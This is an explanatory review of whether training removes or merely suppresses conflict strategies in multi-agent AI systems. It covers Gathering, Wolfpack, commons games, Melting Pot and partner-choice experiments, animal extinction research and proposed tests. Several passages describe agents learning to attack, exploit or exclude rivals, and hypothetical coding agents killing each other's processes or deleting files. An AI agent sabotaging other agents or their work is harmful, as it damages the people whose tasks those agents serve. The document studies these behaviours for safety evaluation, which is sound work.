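# Whether training removes or only suppresses conflict strategies in multi-agent AI systems

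## What would it mean to remove a conflict strategy rather than suppress it?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of agents that act in the same environment, where each agent's actions affect what the others can achieve. An agent is any system that observes a situation and chooses an action in it. Some agents are programs that learn a game by trial and reward. Others are language models (neural networks that learn to continue text) that developers have connected to tools such as a file editor or a command line. Agents can learn to cooperate, but they can also learn to exploit, exclude or sabotage one another. Developers who see hostile behaviour usually train against it, and it often disappears. It is less clear whether training has removed the behaviour or only suppressed it, in which case it may return when the agent's partners, resources or instructions change, or after further training.

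### Agents, rewards and a two-player game

An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a neural network, the policy depends on the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Reinforcement learning adjusts them to make actions that lead to more reward more probable, where reward is a number the environment returns after each action. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formulation, in which the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With several learners, each agent's environment includes the others, so it changes whenever their policies change.

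Du and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by their rewards. In a cooperative system all agents receive the same reward, while in a competitive one the rewards sum to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss. Most of the difficulty lies in mixed-motive systems, where each agent has its own reward and can gain from both fighting and cooperating.

The smallest mixed-motive case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use, the game looks like this, with the row agent's reward first:

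| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other agent does, defecting earns one point more (4 against 3, or 1 against 0). Yet two defectors get 1 each, where two cooperators would have got 3. This makes the game a social dilemma, in which each agent can gain by acting selfishly though all do better if all cooperate. Leibo and colleagues set out the conditions for a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must earn more than mutual defection (3 > 1), cooperating with a defector (3 > 0), and taking turns at exploiting each other (2 × 3 > 4 + 0). There must also be a reason to defect, which can be greed, where exploiting a cooperator earns more than cooperating with it (4 > 3), or fear, where mutual defection earns more than being the one exploited (1 > 0). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, so training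 that only makes partners more trustworthy addresses the fear but leaves the extra point for exploiting a cooperator.

"Conflict" covers several kinds of conduct. Two coding agents on a shared server are competing, without harming each other, if both speed up their programs because the server runs the fastest job first. If they have agreed to use half the memory each and one takes three quarters, that agent has defected. The other retaliates if it then withholds test results that the first one needs. If either agent terminates the other's process or deletes its files, that is violent conflict, which here means action that disables or destroys another agent or its work. A conflict strategy is a policy, or part of one, that gains by harming, excluding, exploiting or retaliating against another agent, so plain competition is not included. Results for one kind of conduct don't necessarily hold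 for another, since an agent that never deletes a rival's files may still take more than its agreed share of memory.

### What training can change

Suppose that before training, a coding agent terminates its rival's process in one out of fifty disputes over memory, and only when a deadline is close. After training, it does so in none. At least three changes could explain this. The agent may have lost the capability and can no longer find or carry out the attack. It may still have the capability but have lost the tendency to use it. Or it may still have the tendency, but only under narrower conditions, perhaps a combination of deadline and partner that never came up in training.

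Loss of capability would be the most reassuring outcome, but it is also the least likely for a general-purpose agent. The agent needs to be able to terminate its own hung jobs, and the same command terminates a rival's process. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that some capabilities for cooperation are close to capabilities for coercion. An agent that can model what its partner wants can also work out what would hurt that partner.

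A peaceful record can also be misleading if an agent lacks the skill to attack. Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a game called Gathering, in which each agent earns 1 point per apple and can fire a beam at the other. Two hits take the rival out of the game for a set number of steps. Agents with larger neural networks learned to attack more. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that hitting a moving rival is hard to learn, whereas an agent can pick apples while almost ignoring the other player. A small network that leaves its rival alone may therefore do so only because it hasn't learned to hit it. In their second game, Wolfpack, the difficult skill was hunting together, and there the larger networks cooperated more.

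### Removed, suppressed, rediscovered

A conflict strategy counts as removed if the agent no longer produces it under any tested condition and relearns it no faster than a comparable agent that never had it. It counts as suppressed if it is absent under the training conditions but returns when conditions change or after a little further training. This return is called reactivation. Its cause matters because changed conditions can bring the strategy back without changing the agent's weights, while further training alters them. Nobody can test every condition, so a finding of removal is always provisional.

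Research on machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget particular data, makes nearly the same distinction. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) separates removing information from a model's weights from suppressing content in its outputs, and criticizes policy discussions for treating the two as one. The survey *SoK* (2025) classifies unlearning methods the same way and notes that full, irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. The usual standard for removal in this field is a new model trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. For conflict, the equivalent would be an agent of the same design that never learned conflict strategies, and most of the tests below need one as a control.

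Bogen and colleagues put the field's phrase "gold standard" in quotation marks, though, because even the retrained model can produce what the developers wanted to remove. If a developer deleted every picture of Spiderman from the training data, the model could still produce pictures resembling Spiderman, since models generalise beyond their training examples.

The same thing happens more easily with conflict strategies, because agents can learn them from the environment itself. In this process, called rediscovery, an agent works out a conflict strategy from its present incentives rather than from a stored habit. An agent with blank memory, playing single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, will find defection by trying both actions and keeping the one that brings the higher reward. A less obvious case is Gathering, where neither agent is rewarded for removing the other. Leibo and colleagues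 still found that agents learned highly aggressive policies where apples grew back slowly or a hit kept the rival away for long, and milder ones where apples were plentiful or the absence was short. These agents started with no learned strategies, so an agent whose conflict strategy had been completely erased could learn the same attacks again if apples became scarce.

A rediscovered attack and a reactivated one may look identical, but they call for different remedies. Better training might deal with a stored habit, but it will do little about an attack that any capable agent would find profitable. The remedy there is to change the payoff or what the agent is able to do. A simple reinforcement-learning agent needs further training to rediscover an attack, but a language-model agent may be able to reason its way to sabotage within a single task, with its weights fixed.

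### Four tests

The simplest test is to freeze the weights and change what the agent meets, such as its partner, the scarcity of a resource, or its instructions. If hostile behaviour appears, the agent can't have learned it during the test. Outside conflict research, *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reviews earlier findings in which language models regained seemingly lost abilities when researchers only reworded the prompt. The most common mistake is to conclude that a strategy has been removed because the tests produced no hostility, when an untested condition could still trigger it. Hostile behaviour can mislead too, because a language-model agent may have reasoned out the attack on the spot. Testers can check for this by putting the never-hostile control under the same new condition. If the control attacks just as often, the trained agent's return to hostility is not evidence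 of a stored strategy.

Another approach is to train the agent on the old, conflict-rewarding task again and count the steps it needs to regain a set level of the behaviour. The relearning savings are

savings = 1 − (steps for the formerly hostile agent) / (steps for the never-hostile control),

so zero means no advantage and 0.5 means half the training. The choice of control decides what the number means, as a study of speech recognition shows. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained models on German, switched them to French until almost nothing of their German performance was left, and then taught them German again. These models reached the target accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had only ever had French. Against models that had started on English before French the figure was 12.8%, so most of the gain came from German in particular and little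 from having had just any earlier language. A conflict experiment would need the same pair of controls, one of them an agent with an equally long training history in some peaceful game. A control that starts from random weights, such as *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses for deleted grammar rules, is a looser comparison: the old network may also gain from everything else it has kept.

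In animals, slow relearning does not prove that the original learning was erased. Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, reviews experiments in which a lost fear took significantly longer to come back than it had taken to learn, even though other evidence from the same work confirmed that the original learning had survived. He attributes the delay to the surroundings, which kept reminding the animals of the later lesson. Relearning was faster when the experimenters moved the animals to different surroundings. An experimenter retraining an AI agent to test for erasure might therefore want to do it away from the partners and prompts used in the peace training.

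Researchers can also look inside the network, usually with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity while the network's weights stay frozen. If a probe can detect from that activity that an attack would now succeed, the network carries that information whether or not the agent acts on it. But the agent's behaviour may not depend on that information. In the speech models, a probe identified German sounds better in networks trained on English and then French than in networks trained only on French, though neither had been trained on German. Plantinga and colleagues came closer to identifying a cause by swapping layers between networks, and the relearning advantage shrank most when they swapped the earliest layers. Probes are even more misleading in studies of conflict, because an agent has to track its rival's position merely to avoid it, so finding that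 position in the network's activity isn't evidence of hostility.

The remaining test is to change the incentive and see whether behaviour follows. A fine of 2 points on every defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma lowers the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 4 to 2 and the payoff for mutual defection to −1, so cooperation is the better choice whatever the other agent does. An agent trained under the fine will probably cooperate. If training continues after the fine is lifted and defection returns no faster than it first appears in a new agent, rediscovery is enough to explain it. If defection returns much faster, the agent had retained something of the strategy. If an agent instead keeps defecting after the fine is introduced, habit is overriding the payoffs, at least for a while. It would be a mistake to credit training with removing defection when the fine is producing the cooperation.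 A smaller mistake would be to read too much into continued cooperation after the fine is lifted. An agent with fixed weights that hasn't been told about the new payoffs will keep cooperating, which shows only that it has no information about the change.

None of the four is enough alone to establish removal. A single clear positive, with the right control, is enough to refute it.

### Extinction in animals

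Psychologists have studied a version of this problem for a century. In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone and then receives a shock, until the tone alone produces fear. The experimenter then plays the tone repeatedly without the shock, and the fear fades. This is called extinction, and it also works for rewarded actions, such as pressing a lever for food that no longer comes. The evidence mostly suggests that the animal has not unlearned the connection. Bouton, Maren and McNally (2020), in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of pavlovian and instrumental extinction learning*, conclude that both types of extinction depend mainly on new learning that inhibits the old response, without substantial erasure, and that the inhibition appears chiefly in the context where the animal learned it.

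Four kinds of recovery support this view, all of which Bouton describes in his 2002 review.

- Renewal is the return of the response when the context changes. In one experiment rats had 8 pairings of a signal with shock in one chamber and 84 extinction trials in another. Fear had gone after about 20 of those trials, and it still came back in the original chamber. In other studies renewal survived more than 160 extinction trials.
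- Reinstatement follows exposure to the shock or the food on its own, without the signal.
- Spontaneous recovery needs only time. In an experiment that *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes, rats tested up to 14 days after extinction showed more fear the longer the delay.
- Rapid reacquisition is the animal counterpart of relearning savings. Rabbits regained an extinguished eye-blink response faster than new animals learned it.

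Another effect, resurgence, may be the closest match to training an agent out of conflict. *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) defines it as the return of an extinguished response when a more recently rewarded alternative becomes less rewarding. If attacking is the old response and cooperating the new one, we would expect attacks to return when cooperation stops being rewarded, even if attacking is no more rewarding than before.

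Bouton attributes the whole pattern to the order of learning. The first thing an animal learns about a signal carries over well to new places. It stores the second more like an exception, tied to the place where the learning happened. Extinction in three different chambers therefore reduced renewal in a new one, though probably without abolishing it, and it helped less when the original fear had also been learned in three chambers. He concludes that prevention deserves more effort, because the first lesson is the stable one. If artificial agents followed the same rule, an agent that learned to fight first and to keep the peace second would be a worse prospect than one that learned them in the opposite order.

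It is an open question whether AI systems follow the pattern seen in animals, where extinction mostly suppresses an association rather than erasing it, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. Even in animals, *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* mentions data suggesting that some erasure also occurs. The mathematics of artificial learning also permits erasure. The Rescorla-Wagner model, a classic theory of conditioning, changes the strength V of an association on each trial by αβ(λ − V), where λ is the strength that the outcome supports and αβ is the learning rate. When the outcome is removed, λ = 0, and V shrinks by the same fraction each trial until practically nothing is left. *The computational nature of memory modification* notes that this model is widely accepted to be wrong about animals because it treats extinction as unlearning.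 But Qiao (2025) shows in *Attention as Conditioning* that one family of language-model components updates its short-term memory by exactly this rule. He proves that under simplified conditions an extinguished association in these components cannot recover spontaneously, and he finds no such recovery in trained models either. This shows that the animal pattern doesn't hold for all learning systems. However, the result only covers associations that a model forms while reading a single input, not what training does to the weights, which is where a conflict strategy would normally be stored.

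Another difference is that stored weights do not change over time while nobody is using them. A network tested after 14 days is the same as it was on day one, so spontaneous recovery in the strict sense has no counterpart unless the date reaches the agent through its input. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025) goes further and lists the rapid return of extinguished behaviour among the properties that are hard to reconcile with how neural networks train and behave. That claim looks too strong, because *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* cites language models that regained lost abilities from a few old examples, which at least outwardly resembles rapid reacquisition.

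The parallel is weakest when other agents are involved. A rat returns to an unchanged chamber, but an agent that starts firing its beam again in Gathering faces a rival that may learn to fire back. According to Leibo and colleagues, mutual defection there typically means that the two take turns removing each other. Firing back also benefits a player, because one that never does so never gets the apples to itself. A rise in attacks across the system can therefore begin with one agent's stored habit and continue as new learning in its partner, and counting beam shots alone cannot distinguish the habit from the new learning.

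## When do learning agents fight, and do peaceful ones start when conditions change?

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Much of the research on how artificial agents come to fight starts from Gathering and Wolfpack, two games that Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2017. An agent in these games cooperates or defects through its behavior over a thousand moves, rather than with a single choice as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it has to learn the skills for either. Leibo and colleagues call this kind of game a sequential social dilemma. To test whether a game qualifies, they play sets of peaceful and aggressive policies against each other, enter the long-run rewards in a two-by-two table, and check whether the table meets the conditions for a social dilemma.

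The agents learn by deep Q-learning. Each has a neural network that estimates a value Q(s, a) for every action a in a situation s, which is the discounted reward the agent can expect from then on. After each move, learning pushes the estimate by an amount proportional to

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation and γ is the discount factor. Firing the beam in Gathering never earns a reward in itself, so any value it acquires has to come through the middle term, from the apples an agent can collect once its rival is out of play. Aggression is therefore a kind of investment. With the default γ of 0.99, an apple 50 steps away counts for 0.61 of an apple now, and with γ = 0.9 it would count for only 0.005. As this would suggest, Leibo and colleagues found that agents with a higher discount factor attacked more readily.

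In the main experiment, agents trained for 40 million steps at each combination of apple regrowth time and removal time. The measure of aggression was the number of times an agent fired, divided by the time both agents were in play. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and removals were long. This difference appeared quite early in training and mostly lasted. When the firing rate changed with later learning, it almost always rose. In the most plentiful environments, even the most patient agents did not learn to attack, because apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, so an agent gained nothing by having them all to itself.

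So hardly any agents in Gathering learned to fight and then to stop. The game provides good evidence that incentives can lead agents to rediscover conflict, but poor evidence about whether training can remove it.

A low rate of fire also doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has a peaceful policy. Agents trained on a larger store of past experience fired less, and Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that extra experience of the other agent improves dodging more than aim. Some of these agents may have fired less because they kept missing, in which case a slower partner could make firing worthwhile again.

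In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them catches it, every wolf within a set radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for joint captures was larger or the radius was wider. Some learned to meet up before hunting, while others learned to find the prey and wait beside it for their partner. The payoff tables for both games are often Prisoner's Dilemmas, but fighting is the harder skill in Gathering, while cooperating is the harder skill in Wolfpack. If training against conflict only damaged an agent's more complicated skills, it would look like a success in Gathering and a failure in Wolfpack.

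For the question of whether peaceful agents turn hostile, the experiment's main limitation is that the peaceful and aggressive policies came from separate training runs, so it doesn't follow any agent from plenty to scarcity. As a partial exception, Leibo and colleagues appear to have filled in their payoff tables by playing agents trained in plenty at every level of scarcity they tested. When explaining why exploited agents get such low rewards, they remark that the exploited agent "does not try to tag its rival". If this held in the scarce environments too, then agents trained in plenty stayed peaceful there for at least an episode. But Leibo and colleagues reported only the rewards from these matches, not how often the agents fired.

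### When the agents cause the scarcity themselves

One early experiment follows the same agents from plenty into scarcity, although nobody planned the change. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied a resource that, like a fishery, is open to anyone and shrinks with use. In their game, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch that agents pick bare stays bare until the episode ends. Agents can fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps. Again, the hit itself doesn't change either agent's reward.

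Training went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes, apples were plentiful. The agents began by moving and firing at random, but quickly learned not to fire because it brought them nothing. They also got better at finding apples, and from about episode 900 they were good enough to deplete the supply. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. From about episode 1,500, they learned that when apples are very scarce, tagging a rival leaves its apples for the tagger. They then learned to tag each other at progressively higher levels of abundance.

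A tester examining these agents at episode 800 would have found them peaceful and becoming more so. The environment's rules never changed after that, but the agents' own skill at harvesting changed the conditions they lived in. This is a problem for any safety test that sets its conditions in advance and assumes they will last.

This is again rediscovery rather than the return of a suppressed strategy. The firing that disappeared in the first phase was random and had never earned anything, so there was no attack strategy for training to suppress. Learning early that firing is useless may have delayed learning to attack, or early practice with the beam may have sped it up. Perolat and colleagues had no control group that faced scarcity without the peaceful phase, so their experiment can't show whether either happened.

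The experiment can't distinguish between two explanations for why fighting spread to situations where apples were abundant. The agents may have carried over a habit from scarcity, or tagging may have helped them in abundance too, since removing rivals protects the stock of apples. Two results give the second explanation some support. As the fighting increased, the total harvest recovered and ended slightly above its original level, and when Perolat and colleagues switched the beam off, agents learned to harvest much less sustainably. To test which explanation is right, one could freeze the weights of the late-stage agents, put them in an orchard so rich that tagging brings no benefit, and see whether they still fire.

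Another of their experiments gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent learned to drive the others out of a territory and harvest sustainably inside it. It collected more apples than the rest while moving over a smaller part of the map. Inequality rose on maps where walls and chokepoints made territory easier to defend. Such exclusion is a conflict strategy by the definition used here, but it also helps the group by limiting overharvesting. Training that removed it without adding another limit on harvesting could leave everyone with fewer apples.

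### New partners

Besides scarcity, the other obvious thing to change is the partner. Du and colleagues say that an agent meeting strangers should cooperate with those who reciprocate and resist those who try to exploit it. Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games, tests this by placing agents with frozen weights among partners they never met in training.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes a version of the apple commons. In one scenario, five tested agents share the orchard with two visitors that over-harvest and are quick to zap anyone nearby. These visitors had trained alongside bots that earned extra reward for zapping. In another scenario, the two visitors over-harvest but never zap. These scenarios could test whether peaceful agents turn violent around violent partners, but researchers would have to count the zaps rather than rely on the score. The score measures how much reward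 the agents collect, and the suggested solution to both scenarios is for the tested agents to zap the visitors whenever they come too close to a patch. An agent whose aggression had truly disappeared would probably score badly.

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, did look at behaviour as well as scores. Their method has three steps. They first trained four agents with different attitudes to other agents' rewards, by replacing each agent's reward with

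own reward × cos θ + average reward of the others × sin θ.

At θ = 0° the agent is selfish. At 75° it values the others' reward almost four times as much as its own, and at −15° it is slightly spiteful. The researchers then froze these four agents and trained an ordinary selfish agent alongside them for a billion frames. They then froze that agent and paired it with ten new kinds of partner from Melting Pot. These included steady cooperators, steady defectors, partners that copy the agent's last move, and one that cooperates for three interactions and defects from then on. As a control, they trained other agents with four selfish partners instead of the varied ones.

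In these games, two agents walk around collecting green and red tokens and then interact. An agent that carries more green than red counts as cooperating. The reward depends on which of three classic games the designers choose. The numbers below are the agent's own payoffs, and the last column describes the frozen agents that had trained with the varied partners.

| Game | Partner cooperates: cooperate / defect | Partner defects: cooperate / defect | What the frozen agents tended to do |
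|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4 / 2 | 0 / 2 | Cooperate with cooperators, defect with defectors |
| Chicken | 3 / 5 | 2 / 0 | Defect against cooperators, cooperate with defectors |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 / 5 | 0 / 1 | Defect against everyone |

In each row, the behaviour matches the action with the higher payoff against that type of partner. The Stag Hunt result is the closest to suppression. A tester who used only cooperative partners would have seen a mostly cooperative agent, but changing the partner brings out defection without any change to the weights. Nobody had trained defection out of this agent, so this isn't a case of failed removal, but it shows that a policy can contain a complete hostile response that a whole class of partners never triggers. Training partners also mattered a great deal here. The control agents, which had met only selfish partners, defected against everyone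 in Stag Hunt, although mutual cooperation would have given them twice the payoff.

The Prisoner's Dilemma result tells us little about whether cooperative agents relapse, since the tested agents never cooperated. Some of their training partners did. Madhushani and colleagues report that these partners learned unconditional strategies, so the cooperators among them kept cooperating even with an agent that had learned to defect every time. The reason is the reward they trained on. With θ = 75°, giving a defector its 5 points is worth 4.8 to the cooperator, while defecting back is worth 1.2. Such an agent had no reason to learn defection, and nobody retrained it on its own points alone to see how long it would take to start defecting.

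These results concern defection only in the mild sense of carrying the wrong tokens. They don't show that the same partners would bring out sabotage, which takes additional skill. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the trained agents seemed to defect against everyone, yet those trained with selfish partners scored 0.777 on a 0-to-1 scale and those trained with varied partners scored 0.738. Madhushani and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. The difference may be noise, since each condition had three training runs, or the count of defections may miss something about how the agents play.

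Results from purely cooperative games are more encouraging. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) describes agents that coordinate with new partners in new environments without further training. But this success isn't evidence that the agents lack a conflict strategy, because no agent can gain by turning on its partner when all rewards are shared.

### Changed rewards

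Changing the payoffs is a more direct way to test cooperation, particularly if the cooperation depends on an artificial incentive. In peer incentivization, agents reward or penalise each other on top of the game's own rewards. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan et al., 2026) tests whether several such schemes keep working when the game's own rewards drift. It keeps the order of the payoffs the same, so the game remains a social dilemma except for brief moments discussed below.

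In MATE, one of the schemes, agents pass each other tokens with a fixed value, here 1. In this study's Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent receives −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. An agent that exploits a cooperator receives 0, and the exploited agent receives −3. Under Altmann and colleagues' payoff formula, tokens add 2 to the reward for mutual cooperation, add 1 to an exploited agent's reward and subtract 1 from the exploiter's. The table shows the results for the original rewards and for those rewards multiplied by 2 and by 5.

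| Game's rewards | Partner cooperates: cooperate / defect | Partner defects: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 1 / −1 | −2 / −2 |
| × 2 | 0 / −1 | −5 / −4 |
| × 5 | −3 / −1 | −14 / −10 |

At the original reward scale, an agent never does worse by cooperating. The token stays the same size as the rewards grow, so it eventually becomes too small to matter. When the rewards double, an agent does better to defect against a defector, so fear is again a motive for defecting. Once they more than triple, it also does better to defect against a cooperator, which restores greed as a motive.

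Altmann and colleagues propose an alternative, called DRIVE, that avoids a fixed value. When an agent does at least as well as it expected, it sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own average reward and the reward it was sent, and both agents adjust their rewards by that difference. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this swaps the payoffs of the exploiter and the exploited agent, so the exploiter gets −3 and the exploited agent gets 0. Cooperation is then the better choice whether the partner cooperates or defects, and it stays so however much the rewards grow or shrink, as long as their order is preserved.

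They ran each scheme 20 times in each of four games, for 4,000 epochs of 10 episodes. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a coin-collecting game for two agents and for four (taking a coin of another agent's colour costs that agent 2 points), and a 12-agent apple commons with a tagging beam. There were four schedules of change:

- a steady increase, to 5 times the original rewards by the end;
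- a steady decay, to under 2% of the original;
- a jump to 10 times the original, with a further step up every 1,000 epochs;
- a fading oscillation, in which rewards repeatedly drop to almost nothing and come back.

DRIVE kept its level of cooperation under the first three. MATE did so in only one case, the apple commons with steadily increasing rewards. In all other cases its cooperation fell significantly, sometimes below that of ordinary learners with no incentive scheme. The size of the token explains only part of this, because cooperation under MATE also fell when rewards decayed, where the token should have been more than large enough.

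MATE's failure under growing rewards is consistent with rediscovery. Defection became advantageous, and agents that were still learning found it. A stored habit isn't needed to explain the result, but the experiment can't rule one out because it didn't compare these agents with new ones meeting the larger rewards for the first time. DRIVE succeeds without removing defection, because its exchange makes cooperation the selfish choice, much as the fine on defection did in the earlier example. Altmann and colleagues state that if every agent stops taking part in the exchange, only ordinary learning remains and mutual defection becomes possible again.

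The timing of the changes is also a problem, because in three of the four schedules the rewards differ or drift from the start of training. As a result, the agents never had a settled period of cooperation for the change to disturb. The oscillating schedule comes closest to providing one. By its formula, rewards first fall almost to zero around epoch 785, and again around epochs 2,356 and 3,927. At those points every action earns the same tiny reward, leaving no dilemma. Cooperation dipped there and quickly recovered under DRIVE, but did not recover from its dips under MATE.

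This somewhat resembles resurgence in animals, where an old response returns because the newer one is no longer rewarded. Cooperation weakened when it lost its reward, even though defection had not become more attractive. It is at least as likely that the policy drifted because learning updates are mostly noise when no action is better than any other. Noise would be enough to explain defection drifting toward the level of random play during the dips, but a rise well above that level would favour a stored habit.

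The behavior is also mostly exploitation rather than violence. Only the apple commons has a beam that agents can fire at each other, and the main measure there is how late in an episode agents still find apples.

### Partner choice

In the experiments so far, agents couldn't choose their partners. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) tests what happens when they can. Each of 20 selfish agents sees what every other agent did in its last game, then picks one to play a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with. The chosen agent can't refuse. When the same population was paired at random as a control, the agents quickly learned to defect and never learned anything else.

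In the average over 14 runs with partner choice, all the agents also learned to defect at first, because a good reputation brings no benefit until agents learn to choose partners well. By about episode 2,500 they had learned to pick cooperative partners, and exploited them. Exploitation began to fall steeply at about episode 5,000, as more agents learned to defect against partners that had just defected. Mutual cooperation rose steadily from around episode 7,500 and became the most common outcome at 10,000, when 90% of the agents chosen as partners had cooperated in their last game. After about 15,000 episodes the population had mostly settled into cooperation.

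The strategy behind this is tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action. Agents could see only one past action, so the only other possible strategies were to always cooperate, always defect, or do the opposite of what the partner did. An agent that punished a defector by defecting looked like a defector itself in the next round, so others were less likely to choose it. For part of the training, agents that always cooperated earned the most, because they never looked like defectors and the tit-for-tat agents did the punishing. When agents tried random actions too rarely, the population never reached cooperation, even with twice as many episodes. When they tried them too often, the population moved through the phases faster but cooperated less in the end.

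Training did not remove defection from the tit-for-tat agents. Their policy cooperates after cooperation and defects after defection, so defection is still present in the weights and any defecting partner will trigger it. Training only suppressed it, although no designer specified this policy. These agents also learned to defect before they learned to cooperate, which makes defection more likely to return if Bouton's account of extinction in animals applies to them.

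Anastassacos and colleagues never took partner choice away again once cooperation had formed. Some of what would happen can be worked out for an idealised population in which every agent plays tit-for-tat, pairing is random and the weights are frozen. In the experiment agents acted at random 5% of the time, and half of those random actions are defections. If a fraction c of the population cooperated in the last round, the expected fraction in the next is

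0.95c + 0.025.

In this calculation, the cooperation rate starts at 100%, falls to 68% after 20 rounds and then levels off at 50%, even though no agent learns anything new. It falls because occasional random defections set off retaliation, and without partner choice, agents can't avoid those who have just retaliated. If a fifth of the agents always tried to cooperate, the rate would level off at about 90%.

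The random-pairing control suggests that the population would return to universal defection if learning continued. If it did so faster than new agents, the cause could be either a habit kept from the early phase of defection or the retaliation just described. Telling these apart would require another control group, made up of tit-for-tat agents that had never gone through universal defection.

### The test nobody seems to have run

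The simplest way to test whether peaceful agents start fighting when conditions change is to train them where resources are plentiful, freeze their weights, move them to where resources are scarce, and count the attacks. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this with reinforcement-learning agents, perhaps partly because of the available test environments. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenSocialJax* that existing benchmarks, including Melting Pot, are not designed to vary the hidden rules of a social dilemma. Their own benchmark does vary them, but they use it to test language models. *The Energy Society* (2026), which halves the supply of jobs, also appears to test language models.

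*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023), the nearest match, is older and measures greed in foraging rather than attack. It reports tests of 50 agents that had evolved in a large shared world, in small environments with either few or many resources. Nine were greedier when resources were low, and the other 41 showed no significant difference. So scarcity can change how some already evolved agents behave, but it would be a stretch to predict violence from greed in foraging.

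A study unrelated to fighting is a good model for designing a proper test. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) simulated 448 agents that produce a shared resource and 192 that only consume it, all learning where to move on a ring of 64 patches. After training, they froze the policies and combined agents with partners from other training conditions. When placed with randomly moving consumers, producers that had trained with such consumers crowded together strongly, scoring 24.7 on a measure where random placement gives about 1. Producers that had trained with learning consumers scored only 11.0 in the same setting. Since both groups had the same kind of partners and no agent was still learning, the difference must come from what each group had learned in training. Zhang and Zhao fixed in advance which agents produce and which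 only consume, so no agent could turn hostile, but the same recombination would work in Gathering.

Moving peaceful agents into scarcity tests for suppression only if they have fought before. An agent trained only in plenty has no attack strategy to suppress, so if it starts firing after further training, it has discovered the strategy. One group should therefore train in scarcity until it fights, then in plenty until it stops, and then return to scarcity with frozen weights. A control group should train only in plenty before the same move. If the first group fires and the control doesn't, the peaceful period had only suppressed the attack. If neither fires, both can resume training, and the relearning savings are how much sooner the first group starts firing. Both groups should face the same frozen partner that never fires back, so that retaliation doesn't affect the count. The testers should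 also switch off random exploration, because at the 10% rate that Leibo and colleagues used at the end of training, an agent with eight possible actions fires in 1.25% of its steps by chance alone.

Getting agents to stop firing in the middle stage could be difficult. In Gathering, continued training almost never reduced aggression, although no agent there moved from scarcity to plenty. An agent that keeps firing when apples are plentiful loses little more than the time it spends firing, so it may take a very long time to stop.

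## What does reinforcement learning do to a strategy that stops paying?

Few of these experiments track what happens to a strategy after agents abandon it, but the learning rules determine which stored numbers change when a strategy no longer earns the most reward. The worked examples in this section use invented payoffs.

### Policy gradient: defection fades slowly

A policy-gradient agent stores a number θ(a) for each action a, called a logit. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by making p(a) proportional to exp(θ(a)). Each update raises the logit of an action that earns more than the agent's current average and lowers the logit of one that earns less. For a single repeated choice, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the rule as

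change in θ(a) = η p(a) (r(a) − r̄),

where η is the learning rate, r(a) is the reward for action a and r̄ is the average reward under the current policy.

Suppose that an agent can cooperate (C) or defect (D), and that cooperation earns 1 point more. Then cooperation beats the average by p(D), and defection falls short of it by p(C). Each update therefore raises the logit of cooperation by η p(C) p(D) and lowers the logit of defection by the same amount. If g is the gap between the two logits, and t is the number of updates multiplied by η, then for small steps

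dg/dt = 2 p(C) p(D) = 1 / (1 + cosh g).

From an even start, where g = 0, the solution is t = g + sinh g.

| Probability of defection | Gap g | Time t |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 506 |

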